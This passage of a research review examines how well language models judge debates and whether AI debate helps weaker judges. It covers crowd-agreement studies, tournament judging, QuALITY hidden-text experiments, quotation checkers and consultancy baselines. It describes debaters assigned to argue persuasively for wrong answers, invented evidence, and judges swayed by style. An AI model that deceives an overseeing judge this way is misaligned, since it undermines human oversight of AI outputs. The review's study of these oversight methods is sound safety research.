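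They say in their abstract that LLMs exceed humans at evaluating debates, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the models as matching human performance. The weaker description is better supported. The annotators agreed with the audience on 58 and 59 of their 75 debates, and at GPT-4's rate they would have agreed on about 65. With a sample this small, each human score is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, and GPT-4's score falls within both ranges. The models' scores also come from the set of 1,500 debates, and comparing models and annotators on the same 75 would have been more informative.

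GPT-4 also had an advantage over the human annotators because its 86.2% is the best of four results that Liu, Liu and He got by changing the labels for the two sides. The annotators' scores were not selected this way. GPT-4 scored 86.2% with the labels "1" and "-1", 84.5% with "A" and "B", and 79.7% with "Pro" and "Con", the most natural choice. The score with "Pro" and "Con" is one point above the better annotator's.

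A larger sample would not solve the other problem, that the "right answer" is a crowd's vote. Suppose every reader has a 75% chance of preferring the side that most readers prefer. A single reader will then match a large audience's verdict in 75% of debates. A model that has learned what most readers like could match it in all of them without reading any more carefully than they do. Averaging removes individual voters' quirks from the label, but a lone annotator's quirks still lower that annotator's agreement with it. So even a clear win for GPT-4 would mean that it predicts a crowd better than one person does. That is useful for predicting how an audience will vote, but it doesn't make GPT-4 a better judge of argument than the people in the audience.

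*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used debates from the same website and got very different numbers. GPT-4 agreed with the majority in 60.5% of 833 political debates, and individual voters did so 60.7% of the time. Llama 2 agreed in 24.9%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing among three options.

Much of the drop probably comes from which debates Rescala and colleagues kept. They required at least three votes but no minimum margin, so close contests stayed in. Liu, Liu and He had dropped every debate in which the audience split almost evenly, and those are presumably the hardest to judge. Rescala and colleagues also allowed a tie as an answer, and they left out debates in which one side wrote over 25% more than the other, which removes some one-sided contests. To fit the smallest model's input limit, they cut whole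 rounds from the end of long debates, so the models sometimes judged a debate without its closing arguments.

The human benchmark is much firmer here because it draws on 4,871 votes instead of 75 debates, but its definition is ambiguous. Rescala and colleagues describe it in one place as a voter's agreement with the other voters and in another as agreement with the overall majority. The overall majority would include the voter's own vote, which would raise the human score, especially in a debate with only three votes. If they used that definition, GPT-4 did slightly better than a typical voter, though the gap would still be much smaller than the one between 86% and 78%.

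GPT-4's agreement with the audience was 86% in one study and 60% in the other. In both, it performed roughly as well as an individual person, so the difference comes more from the debates than from GPT-4.

### How far people agree on a winner

Professional annotators don't agree much on who won a debate. de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had five of them annotate 51 debates, most between a person and a language model and the rest between two models. The annotators, who didn't know that some debaters were models, extracted the arguments and assessed whether each one gave reasons, whether those reasons were relevant, and whether the speaker had answered the counterarguments. The average weighted kappa between annotators was 0.86 on these questions, but only 0.41 when they had to choose a winner or call a draw.

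The annotators agreed about almost everything that should decide a winner, but they could still disagree about the winner because that depends on how much each argument counts. Two people can agree that A's evidence was strong and B's rebuttal was thorough but disagree about which matters more. This disagreement limits how closely any model can match human verdicts. Where people have a kappa of 0.41 with one another, a model that has the same kappa with them is doing as well as a person, although the same score would look poor in another setting.

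De Wynter and Yuan then gave the transcripts to four models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1. The models' raw agreement with people on individual criteria reached 81%, but no kappa exceeded 0.6 and some were zero. On the final verdict, people called a draw in 24% of debates, while no model did so in more than 4%. A judge that never calls a draw can therefore agree with these annotators on at most 76% of the debates.

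The LLM judges picked the second player in 62% of debates on average, while human judges split their verdicts almost evenly. The second player in the human–model debates was the model, so the 62% could reflect a preference for the second position or for the way models write, and this study can't separate the two.

de Wynter and Yuan also checked whether each judge's winner was the side to whose arguments it had given more points. For people this held 73% of the time. For the models the average was 55%, with Phi-3.5 at 71% and DeepSeek R1 at 35%. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that LLMs fail as evaluators because they don't understand what they are asked to do. That goes further than the evidence. People broke the same rule in over a quarter of debates, and a verdict need not be the sum of the points, since one devastating argument can beat three decent ones. The low figures for some models do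 suggest that their scores and their verdicts come from different standards, which is a good reason not to use one as an explanation of the other.

People's verdicts may also mix the quality of the debating with their own opinion of the motion. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B debated 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates, and five people rated each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time. The raters reported their own position on the motion before and after reading, and it tended to move towards the side they named as the winner. Good debating may have persuaded them, or they may have favoured the side they came to agree with. An LLM judge that copies such verdicts also copies whatever mixture of debating quality and opinion they contain. Even when there is a correct answer, LLM and human judges may not agree closely. In *AI Debate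 Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), their verdicts on factual claims about COVID-19 matched in 67.9% of debates.

### Replacing one rater with a model

We can learn little about how a judge judges from a single verdict per debate. The most detailed comparison on debate material, *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), uses marks instead. Its 631 opening speeches, on 76 topics and averaging about 614 words, come from the research behind Project Debater, a debating system that IBM built before the current generation of chatbots. Human expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, which the dataset includes as transcripts. The others came from six automatic methods, including Project Debater itself, the early language model GPT-2, and programs that strung together arguments written by people.

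Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The original researchers had mixed in control speeches to catch careless raters. Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models essentially the same instructions.

The first test checks whether a model could take a rater's place. It takes two people who both rated at least 50 of the same speeches and computes the weighted kappa between them. A model then replaces each person in turn, and the test computes the kappa between the model and the remaining person. Averaging over all such pairs gives a human–human figure and, for each model, a human–model figure. If a model's figure is as high as the human–human figure, the model agrees with people as well as people agree with one another.

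Several models passed, and Qwen-2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, agreed with the human judges more than they agreed with each other. As on debate.org, a model can do this without being a better judge. Each person has quirks that lower their agreement with others, so a model whose scores are near the middle of human opinion can agree with either of two people more than they agree with each other.

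Surprisingly, two much smaller models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, beat GPT-4o, a far more capable system. This could have been noise, because any two people had rated relatively few speeches in common. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore ran a second test, comparing each model's ranking of all 631 speeches with the ranking by average human mark, using a version of Kendall's tau that handles ties. Averaging the marks evens out the quirks of individual raters.

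Larger models generally did better on both tests, with a marked jump at about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). But o3, one of OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models at the time, did comparatively badly. Asking a model to explain its mark before giving it helped most of the larger models slightly and harmed some of the smaller ones, which may have failed more often to reply in the required form.

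Kappa and tau sometimes ranked the judges differently. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the larger Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau, because the models use the scale differently. Stronger models tended to give lower marks than people did but still put the speeches in a similar order. If people give three speeches 3, 4 and 5, for example, and a model gives them 1, 2 and 4, the ranking is identical but none of the marks match, which lowers kappa but not tau. A weaker model that gives 3s and 4s about as often as people do can score well on kappa even if it ranks the speeches only roughly as people do.

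Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models are more decisive and exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches, and that averaging fifteen human marks smooths out extremes. Averaging can explain why human scores for single speeches cluster together, but it can't explain a two-point gap in the mean for a whole group of speeches, because averaging each speech's marks first doesn't change the group's mean. The gap therefore reflects a real difference between how the strong models and people rated GPT-2's speeches.

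A harsh judge that takes a point off both sides of a debate still picks the same winner, but a judge that is harsh only towards a certain kind of speech can change the winner when just one side gives that kind of speech.

Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. Five of the best judges, from different model families, all rated them above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so nobody knows whether they would agree. The human speeches are transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's are divided into paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. Sternlicht and colleagues analysed the explanations of one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, which described GPT-4.1's speeches as the clearest and most coherent. The judges may have rewarded tidy writing. Their earlier agreement with people doesn't show whether they did, because none of the speeches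 they had agreed about were like GPT-4.1's.

These results are for single opening speeches with no replies, so the judges never had to decide whether a rebuttal worked or a side had left a point unanswered. A model could match human raters here and still be poor at picking the winner of a debate.

### Tournament debates and trained judges

Competitive debating offers a more expert standard. In the British Parliamentary format, two teams of two people support a motion and two oppose it, but each team competes against the other three, including the one on its own side. Experienced judges follow a published manual, under which they must decide as an informed ordinary citizen would.

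Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) collected 22 such debates from the knockout rounds of major university championships to test Debatrix, their note-keeping system. They ran every judge three times. Two of the four teams often advance from a knockout round, and naming either one counted as correct. Debatrix, which used GPT-3.5 for all its steps, named a winning team 51.5% of the time. GPT-4, reading the whole debate at once, did so 34.9% of the time. Without the system, GPT-3.5 couldn't fit most of the debates into its input and got none right.

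Debatrix's score is much less impressive when compared with simple baselines. Sixteen of the debates had two winners and six had one, so picking a team at random would be right 43% of the time. GPT-4 did worse than that because it always chose one of the two teams that speak in the second half. Debatrix beat random choice by eight points, but with only 22 debates, that could easily be luck. The Opening Opposition team was among the winners in 16 of the 22, so a judge that picked it every time would have scored 73%. Nobody could have known that in advance, but it shows that scores on such a small and lopsided set mean little.

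Liang and colleagues also used 100 two-sided debates from DebateArt, a website where moderators check the votes and voters must explain them. Voters preferred Pro in 37 debates and Con in 56, and tied in 7. To allow for ties, Liang and colleagues coded the outcomes as 0 for Pro, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for Con. They computed the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared difference) between each judge's verdicts and the voters', and multiplied it by 100. When each judge named the winner directly, GPT-3.5 had an error of 51.2, GPT-4 46.6 and Debatrix 41.8.

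These numbers are hard to interpret, partly because squaring the errors makes a wrong winner count four times as much as an unnecessary tie. A judge that called every debate a tie would have an error of 48.2, better than GPT-3.5. If none of the three judges had called a tie, their errors would correspond to about 24 wrong winners for GPT-3.5, 20 for GPT-4 and 16 for Debatrix, out of the 93 debates that had a winner. On that assumption, Debatrix is a real improvement over GPT-3.5 alone and a modest one over GPT-4. When judging only which side had the better arguments, though, Debatrix had an error of 47.7, no better than calling every debate a tie.

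*DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task with 32 British Parliamentary debates. Models received the transcript and the official judging manual, then had to rank the four teams and both score and rank the eight speakers. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku all misplaced teams by about one position on average. Random ordering would misplace them by 1.25 positions on average, so the models did only a little better than chance.

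The models came within five points of the official speaker score about 70% of the time, which is a weak result because official scores vary so little. They average about 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, a judge that gave every speaker 80 would be within five points over 90% of the time. Tiwari and colleagues note that a five-point tolerance is generous.

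The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. The official judges heard the speeches, with their timing, emphasis and interruptions, while the models read transcripts produced by a speech-recognition program and corrected by another model. Some of the disagreement may come from what the transcripts leave out, and some from the length of the input, which averaged 32,000 tokens. The models of 2026 are far stronger, but no one seems to have published a comparison of their decisions with those of trained debate judges. The weak results of 2024 and 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model could judge the same debates.

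### From verdicts to rankings of models

Some researchers use debates to rank models, so they don't need every verdict to be right. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) had nine models debate one another on 25 open-ended topics, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each pair debated every topic twice, swapping roles, and a model won the topic only if it won both debates. This rule leaves many topics without a winner. Llama-2-70b beat the much smaller Llama-2-7b on nine topics and lost on none, so the other 16 were undecided.

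They compared the final ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Of the 36 pairs that nine models form, three were in opposite order in the two rankings (a share of 0.083), which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.83. This suggests that models people like to talk to also tend to win debates judged by GPT-4. Chatbot Arena's voters never saw these debates, so the result doesn't show that people would have picked the same winners.

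Moniri and colleagues had three student volunteers each judge 50 debates between Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b. The students agreed with GPT-4 on 43, 41 and 38 of them, or 81.3% overall. This resembles the worked example above, but kappa depends on how lopsided the contest was. If both GPT-4 and the students gave 80% of the debates to the larger model, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only about 0.42. Moniri and colleagues don't report how often the students agreed with one another. They also tested only one pair of models, which is a narrow basis for trusting GPT-4's verdicts on the other 35 pairs.

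A ranking can be more reliable than the individual verdicts behind it. If a judge makes mistakes at random, they partly cancel over 50 debates, and the better debater still comes out ahead. But if the judge consistently favours one model's style, the mistakes don't cancel, and more debates only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Moniri and colleagues also had Llama-3-70b judge Llama-2-13b's contests against eight opponents, and it picked the same overall winner as GPT-4 in seven of them. This rules out some peculiarities of GPT-4 as the cause of the results, but not biases that the two judges share.

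### When models agree with each other

Adding more LLM judges makes a verdict more trustworthy only if their errors differ, as with repeated votes from a single judge. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) examined this with data from Touché 2025, a research competition in which systems used retrieved arguments to debate a simulated user. The organisers' annotators marked each reply as passing or failing on four rules of good conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice: Quantity (saying as much as the exchange needs), Quality (saying what is true and supported), Relation (being relevant) and Manner (being clear).

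Two models each from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families scored 4,000 replies on the same four rules. These six models had also written three quarters of the replies. The two Claude models' scores had an average correlation of 0.84, and the two GPT models' scores had one of 0.77. Judges from different families also mostly agreed on the rules of Quantity, Quality and Relation.

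High correlation isn't a fault in itself, since two excellent judges would also agree. But the organisers also scored the models against the annotators' labels, using F1 for approvals averaged over the four rules. The best of the six models reached 0.64, below the 0.67 of a baseline that in effect approved everything.

The six models did worst on quality. The annotators passed 24% of the replies in this part of the competition, so a judge that approved replies at random would be right in about 24% of its approvals. The models were right in only 15% to 18% of theirs. If anything, they were more likely to approve a reply that the annotators had rejected than one they had passed.

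All six judges made the same mistake on one exchange. The topic was "The Earth is not flat", and the simulated user argued that photographs from space prove the Earth is round. The system was supposed to oppose this, but it remarked that photographs alone might not convince everyone and then offered further evidence that the Earth is round. The annotators failed the reply on all four rules because it argued for the user's side. The reply was fluent, sensible and true but useless in a debate, and all six models passed it on all four rules.

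On Quality, the annotators passed every reply from the organisers' simple baseline system but at most 31% of those from any of the six language models' systems. The models' replies may have strayed from the retrieved evidence, or the annotators may have read "Quality" in a narrow sense that the models' prompt didn't convey. Miyaguchi and Johnston argue that the category is too broad, because it can cover factual accuracy, support from evidence, sound reasoning and usefulness in the debate. Some of the gap may therefore come from a misunderstanding of the task rather than poor judgment. A panel of similar models can't reveal such a misunderstanding, because all its members are likely to share it.

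Miyaguchi and Johnston also tried a statistical method that estimates each judge's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others, without human labels. With the six large models as the only LLM judges, it ranked the debating systems exactly as a simple average of their scores did. The judges agreed so closely that the method had almost no disagreement from which to estimate their reliability.

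The ranking changed only when they added seven judges built on LLaMA-8B, a much smaller model. These correlated with the large models at only 0.17 to 0.27, and Kendall's tau between the new ranking and the simple average fell as low as 0.71, on Manner. The small judges weren't necessarily better, since a judge that marks at random would also disagree with the others. Specifying which judges were related brought the method's estimates of their reliability only slightly closer to their official scores, with the correlation on Quality rising from 0.22 to 0.29.

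## Judges who have not read the text the debaters quote from

When a question has a known answer, researchers can score a judge without asking how other people voted. They still need questions that the judge cannot answer alone, and the simplest way to get them is to keep the judge from reading the text that contains the answers.

### Questions about a hidden story

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Its creators gave some people unlimited time to read each text and others 45 seconds to search it. Khan and colleagues kept questions that all the readers with unlimited time, but fewer than half of those with 45 seconds, answered correctly. Each question has four possible answers, and the debate uses the correct one and the wrong one readers found most tempting.

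One question is about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the tempting wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Researchers like to use fiction because general knowledge doesn't help the judge answer questions like this. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

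A long story also gives both sides something to quote. On other datasets, such as tests of factual knowledge, Khan and colleagues found that a model assigned the wrong answer often conceded. A judge looks very accurate when one side concedes, even though the debate hasn't tested the judge.

The stories are in the public domain, so an LLM judge may have seen them in training, as Michael and colleagues warn. One check is the judge's accuracy without any arguments, which varies a good deal between studies. In Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), a version of Claude 2 was right 67.2% of the time without arguments. Reading one argument for each answer raised that only to 73.1%. Memory of the stories could explain the high score without arguments, but so could clues in the wording of the answers.

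### The early experiments

The first attempts found no benefit from argument. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave human judges 90 seconds with the whole story. Judges had only the story in one condition, also saw short excerpts that paid writers had picked to support each answer in a second, and saw the writers' arguments as well in a third. On the largest group of questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments.

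One possible reason was that the writers had not replied to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counter-arguments, and judges had five minutes. Judges with the story and excerpts answered correctly 74.8% of the time. Judges who also read the arguments and counter-arguments answered correctly 72.2% of the time, and the difference was not significant.

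These tests show whether argument helps someone who already has the key excerpts and can search the story. Michael and colleagues did not give the judge the story at all. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, which the software highlighted as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

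Human judges were right in 84% of these debates and 74% of the consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no real difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

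The ten-point lead for human debate is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not devise the consultancy condition until June, and the participants changed over those months.

Their scoring rule gives a second view of the same sessions. A judge who gave the correct answer a final probability p, after choosing to continue t times, scored

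log₂(p) − 0.05t.

The score counts confidence and time as well as accuracy. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates and between −1.24 and −1.16 in the other three conditions, so only in human debates did judges do better on average than if they had not listened.

### People and models as judges

Khan and colleagues showed that debates between models could work too. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, and the researchers chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. They limited speeches to 150 words because LLM judges tend to favour whoever writes more. A consultant, working alone, got 300 words per speech so that the judge had as much to read as in a debate.

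Of 30 human judges recruited, 21 were kept after a training and test phase. They gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were not told which verdicts were right. LLM judges answered the same questions and a larger set of 400.

| What the judge has | LLM judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (unaided) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | about 92% | 89% |

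On the 400 questions, every model that served as judge was again more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help. Without help, the LLM judge answered 48% of the questions correctly, which is no better than chance, so it doesn't seem to have memorized the stories.

The human baselines are less reliable. The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. The 89% comes from QuALITY's own readers on its hard questions. Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every careful reader got right, so they expected people with the story to score higher than 89%.

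The LLM judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy reflects the judge more than the method. Michael (2024), the lead researcher of the human-debater study, pointed out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The consultant is right in half the sessions, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. A 90% belief rate and 54% accuracy mean that the judge believed about 94% of the consultants who were right and 86% of those who were wrong. A more sceptical judge would have narrowed debate's 22-point lead over consultancy, as happened with the human judges, where the lead was 10 points.

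Letting judges ask the debaters questions did not change the accuracy of human judges in debates, and it lowered the accuracy of LLM judges. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear. Combining up to six people's verdicts on each question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

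### Performance gap recovered

A gain of 28 points means more if the judge could have gained at most 30 than if it could have gained 50. Khan and colleagues therefore also report the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the unaided judge and a judge with the text that a method makes up:

PGR = (accuracy with the method − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the text − unaided accuracy).

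For the LLM judge in debate, using the more exact figures of 75.6% and 92.5%, this is

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 ≈ 62%.

Reading a debate transcript of at most 900 words gave the judge more than 60% of the benefit of reading the whole story. Consultancy gave about 13% of that benefit. On the 400 questions, Khan and colleagues reported a figure of 60% for debate, and higher figures for stronger judges.

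PGR depends heavily on the ceiling. With a human ceiling of 89%, debate recovers (88 − 60) / (89 − 60), or 97% of the gap, which suggests that hearing the debate is nearly as good as reading the story. If people with the story would answer all of these questions correctly, the ceiling is 100% and PGR falls to 70%. Combined verdicts suggest that 89% is too low, because groups of judges who had never seen the story scored well above it.

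### What the quotation checker contributes

All of Khan and colleagues' model debates in these comparisons depended on the program that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. The opponent sees these marks in the next round and can attack an unverified quotation. The instructions also tell debaters that repeating a quotation gains them nothing and that they should point out when the other side has no quotations.

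Khan and colleagues ran some debates and consultancies in which the speakers could only argue, with no quotation system, and others in which they could only quote. GPT-4-Turbo judged all of them. Its accuracy fell without quotations, and it was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because people find debates with arguments more natural to read, and because such debates are closer to how people use language models.

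The alien-ship question shows how letting debaters argue freely can help the wrong side. In the example that Parrish and colleagues print, the writer defending the bounty hunters quotes the ship's machine, which worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The quotation is genuine, but it doesn't mention bounty hunters. The writer makes that link by calling unharmed delivery "a requirement typical of bounty hunters". A judge shown only the quotation would have little reason to choose the wrong answer. The side with the correct answer can often find a passage that supports it without explanation, so it loses less when explanations aren't allowed.

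Removing the quotations creates a worse problem, because a debater can then invent a different story. If, in the lighthouse debate, B makes up an entry in which an inspector finds the lamp sabotaged and A replies that the entry doesn't exist, the judge has only their conflicting claims to go on.

Any judge that hasn't read the logbook can pick the wrong winner, however capable it is. Suppose there are two possible logbooks, one in which A's answer is right and one in which B's is. Whichever is real, A describes the first and B describes the second, with equal skill. The transcript is then the same in both cases, so the verdict is too, and it must be wrong in one of them. If the two logbooks are equally likely, the judge's accuracy is 50%. Verified quotations make the transcripts differ, because the program verifies only lines from the real logbook.

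Real debaters don't lie this consistently, so a judge can pick up some clues from the arguments alone. But Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can show the judge evidence that has been checked. They suggest that debates on other subjects would need an equivalent, such as a simulator for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

A checker can't make a debater choose the right passage, though. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge had got wrong and found that in 67% of them the debater with the correct answer had used the evidence poorly. Often the debater didn't quote a line in the story that would have settled the question. In consultancy, 74% of the errors happened partly because the judge could not get the key passage out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer.

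### Why extra rounds added little

Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds and found that LLM judges did best after only one or two, although more rounds should help if debate works because each side exposes the other's mistakes. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge held steady, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's dropped significantly after the second round. The main experiment used three rounds because that was the fewest in which a debater could make a case, criticise the opponent's and answer criticism.

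They suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on, and they believe the loss of accuracy would be smaller if the debater with the right answer were better at finding the best quotations. Their own ratings of draft speeches don't fit the first suggestion, because GPT-4-Turbo rated the wrong side's drafts as less convincing in later rounds and the right side's as more so, although it compared each draft with a dummy opponent. For the weaker judge, a simpler explanation is that it could not keep track of a longer exchange.

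Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one. In Arnesen and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were about as accurate after one round as after two. Debaters in a simultaneous first round have nothing to rebut, so rebuttal seems to have added little in these experiments.

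The human debates may have been different. Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the debates where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. It is hard to tell whether this supports longer debates without knowing how many of the correct verdicts also came after one round.

### Other hidden texts

So far, every accuracy figure for a judge who can't read the text comes from QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues tested the same design on three tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as both debaters and four models as judges. The tasks were QuALITY, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. For GPQA, the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so the debater with the wrong answer had to argue from a text written to show why the other answer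 was right.

Across the three tasks combined, three of the four judges did better with debate than with consultancy or unaided. Gemma7B, the weakest judge, did no better with a debate than without one. Debate therefore helps on texts other than science fiction and with judges other than GPT-4-Turbo, provided the judge is good enough to use what it reads. The size of the gain is harder to compare across tasks, because a model may already know the answer to a question about a Wikipedia article.

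Every judge, including Gemma7B, did best when it could read the article. For texts of this length, then, debate works slightly less well than reading. It would be useful only where the judge can't read the material because there is too much of it or it is secret. Michael and colleagues are hopeful about using debate when there is too much to read, since their human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. But relevant passages are easier to find in a 5,000-word story than in a much larger body of text. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work for a scientific question whose evidence is spread over many published papers.

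Debate also compares less well with a consultant that isn't made to defend the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant argue for the answer it would have chosen itself, it chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 88%. Judges were more accurate with this consultant than in debates where one debater chose its answer in the same way and the other had to oppose it. But when the consultant or the first debater had chosen wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate. Debate is therefore more useful when the consultant is often wrong or can't be trusted, and may make judges less accurate when the consultant is nearly always right.

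### Better judgement, or only better evidence?

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same QuALITY design, states that it forces the judge to decide solely on the quality of the arguments, but much of the evidence contradicts this. In the study by Parrish and colleagues, excerpts helped the judges but arguments did not. The LLM judge used by Khan and colleagues did best when it saw no arguments, and of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during that study, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that checked quotations contribute more than argument on QuALITY, and doubt that people supervising a far more capable AI system would have such a convenient checker.

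But the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the human sessions of Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story and debaters 3.5%, yet judges did ten points worse with the consultants. The consultancies had no one with a reason to quote the passages that the consultant left out. Debate may therefore work mainly by giving the judge evidence from both sides.

Arnesen and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained models to debate and compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant defending one answer, and "double consultancy", in which the judge reads two consultants who defend opposite answers but never see each other's arguments. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% in debate. On harder questions, they were right 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7% of the time. Debate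 beat a single consultant by nine percentage points in both cases. Hearing both sides accounts for almost all of that lead on the easier questions and a little over half on the harder ones.

The remaining 3.7 points on harder questions could come from debaters answering each other. But the same researchers found that one round worked as well as two, so the gain may instead come from debaters having learned during training to anticipate an opponent.

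The judge's ability still matters. On the same 47 questions, people were right after 88% of debates and the LLM judge after 76%. Gemma7B did not benefit from debates that helped three other models. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and current models would probably get more out of the same transcripts, though they still couldn't use a passage that no debater quotes.

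## Judges who see the whole problem but cannot solve it

If the judge in the lighthouse case could read the whole logbook, it would find the forty cans of oil without help. A debate could still be useful if the answer depended on something the judge does badly, such as working out from years of entries how fast the lamp burned oil. This skill gap is probably closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, in which people have every document they need but still can't tell whether an AI system's proof or program is correct.

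When the judge can see the whole problem, a debater has no new evidence to reveal. It can only point to something in the problem and explain why it matters. The judge can check any such claim directly if it is capable enough and makes the effort.

### Little gain over the unaided judge

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested five text tasks in which the judge and debaters saw the same material. These were MMLU (college-level questions on many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite a false answer), GSM8KQA (mathematics problems), PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles) and GPQA (very hard science questions, this time without the expert's explanation). A sixth task, MMMU, added images, which the judge also saw. The debaters and the consultant were all Gemini Pro 1.5.

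Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, as it had on the hidden-text ones. On the text tasks, GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate than unaided (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with a debate. On the image questions, which only Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference between debate and the unaided judge was not significant (p = 0.11).

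Kenton and colleagues set aside two of the four judges when interpreting these results. They think Gemma7B was too weak to learn from a debate, and that Pro 1.5 had no skill gap to overcome because it was judging copies of itself. For the other two, GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0, debate had little or no benefit. Their reasoning is fair, but the evidence for even a small benefit is weak. If debate had no effect on any of the four judges, there would still be about a 14% chance that at least one of four independent tests gave a p-value of 0.037 or lower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes more bluntly that without hidden information, debate does not significantly beat asking the weak judge directly.

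A debate can make a judge less accurate than no debate at all. One plausible reason is that the experimenters assign one debater to defend the wrong answer, and it argues as hard as the other. A judge who would have answered correctly alone now has to resist a fluent argument for the wrong answer.

The debaters' skill also mattered less when nothing was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues ran one-round debates between debaters of different strengths and gave them Elo ratings. On hidden-text tasks, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were stronger. On open-text tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy changed little, perhaps because the judge could consult the question directly and depended less on the debaters. The correct answer was easier for every debater to defend, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. The advantage may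 also be partly artificial, since developers had trained these models to be honest, which could handicap a debater defending a false answer.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Requiring the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time has a large effect on these scores. A judge who sided with the consultant in 90% of sessions, regardless of what the consultant argued, would be right 50% of the time with assigned answers. If the consultant instead argued for the answer it believed, and its beliefs were right 84% of the time, the same judge would be right in 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 77% of sessions without having become any better at judging.

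Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 84% of questions in the five open text tasks and on 71% of the image questions. Kenton and colleagues call the version in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend "open consultancy". *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

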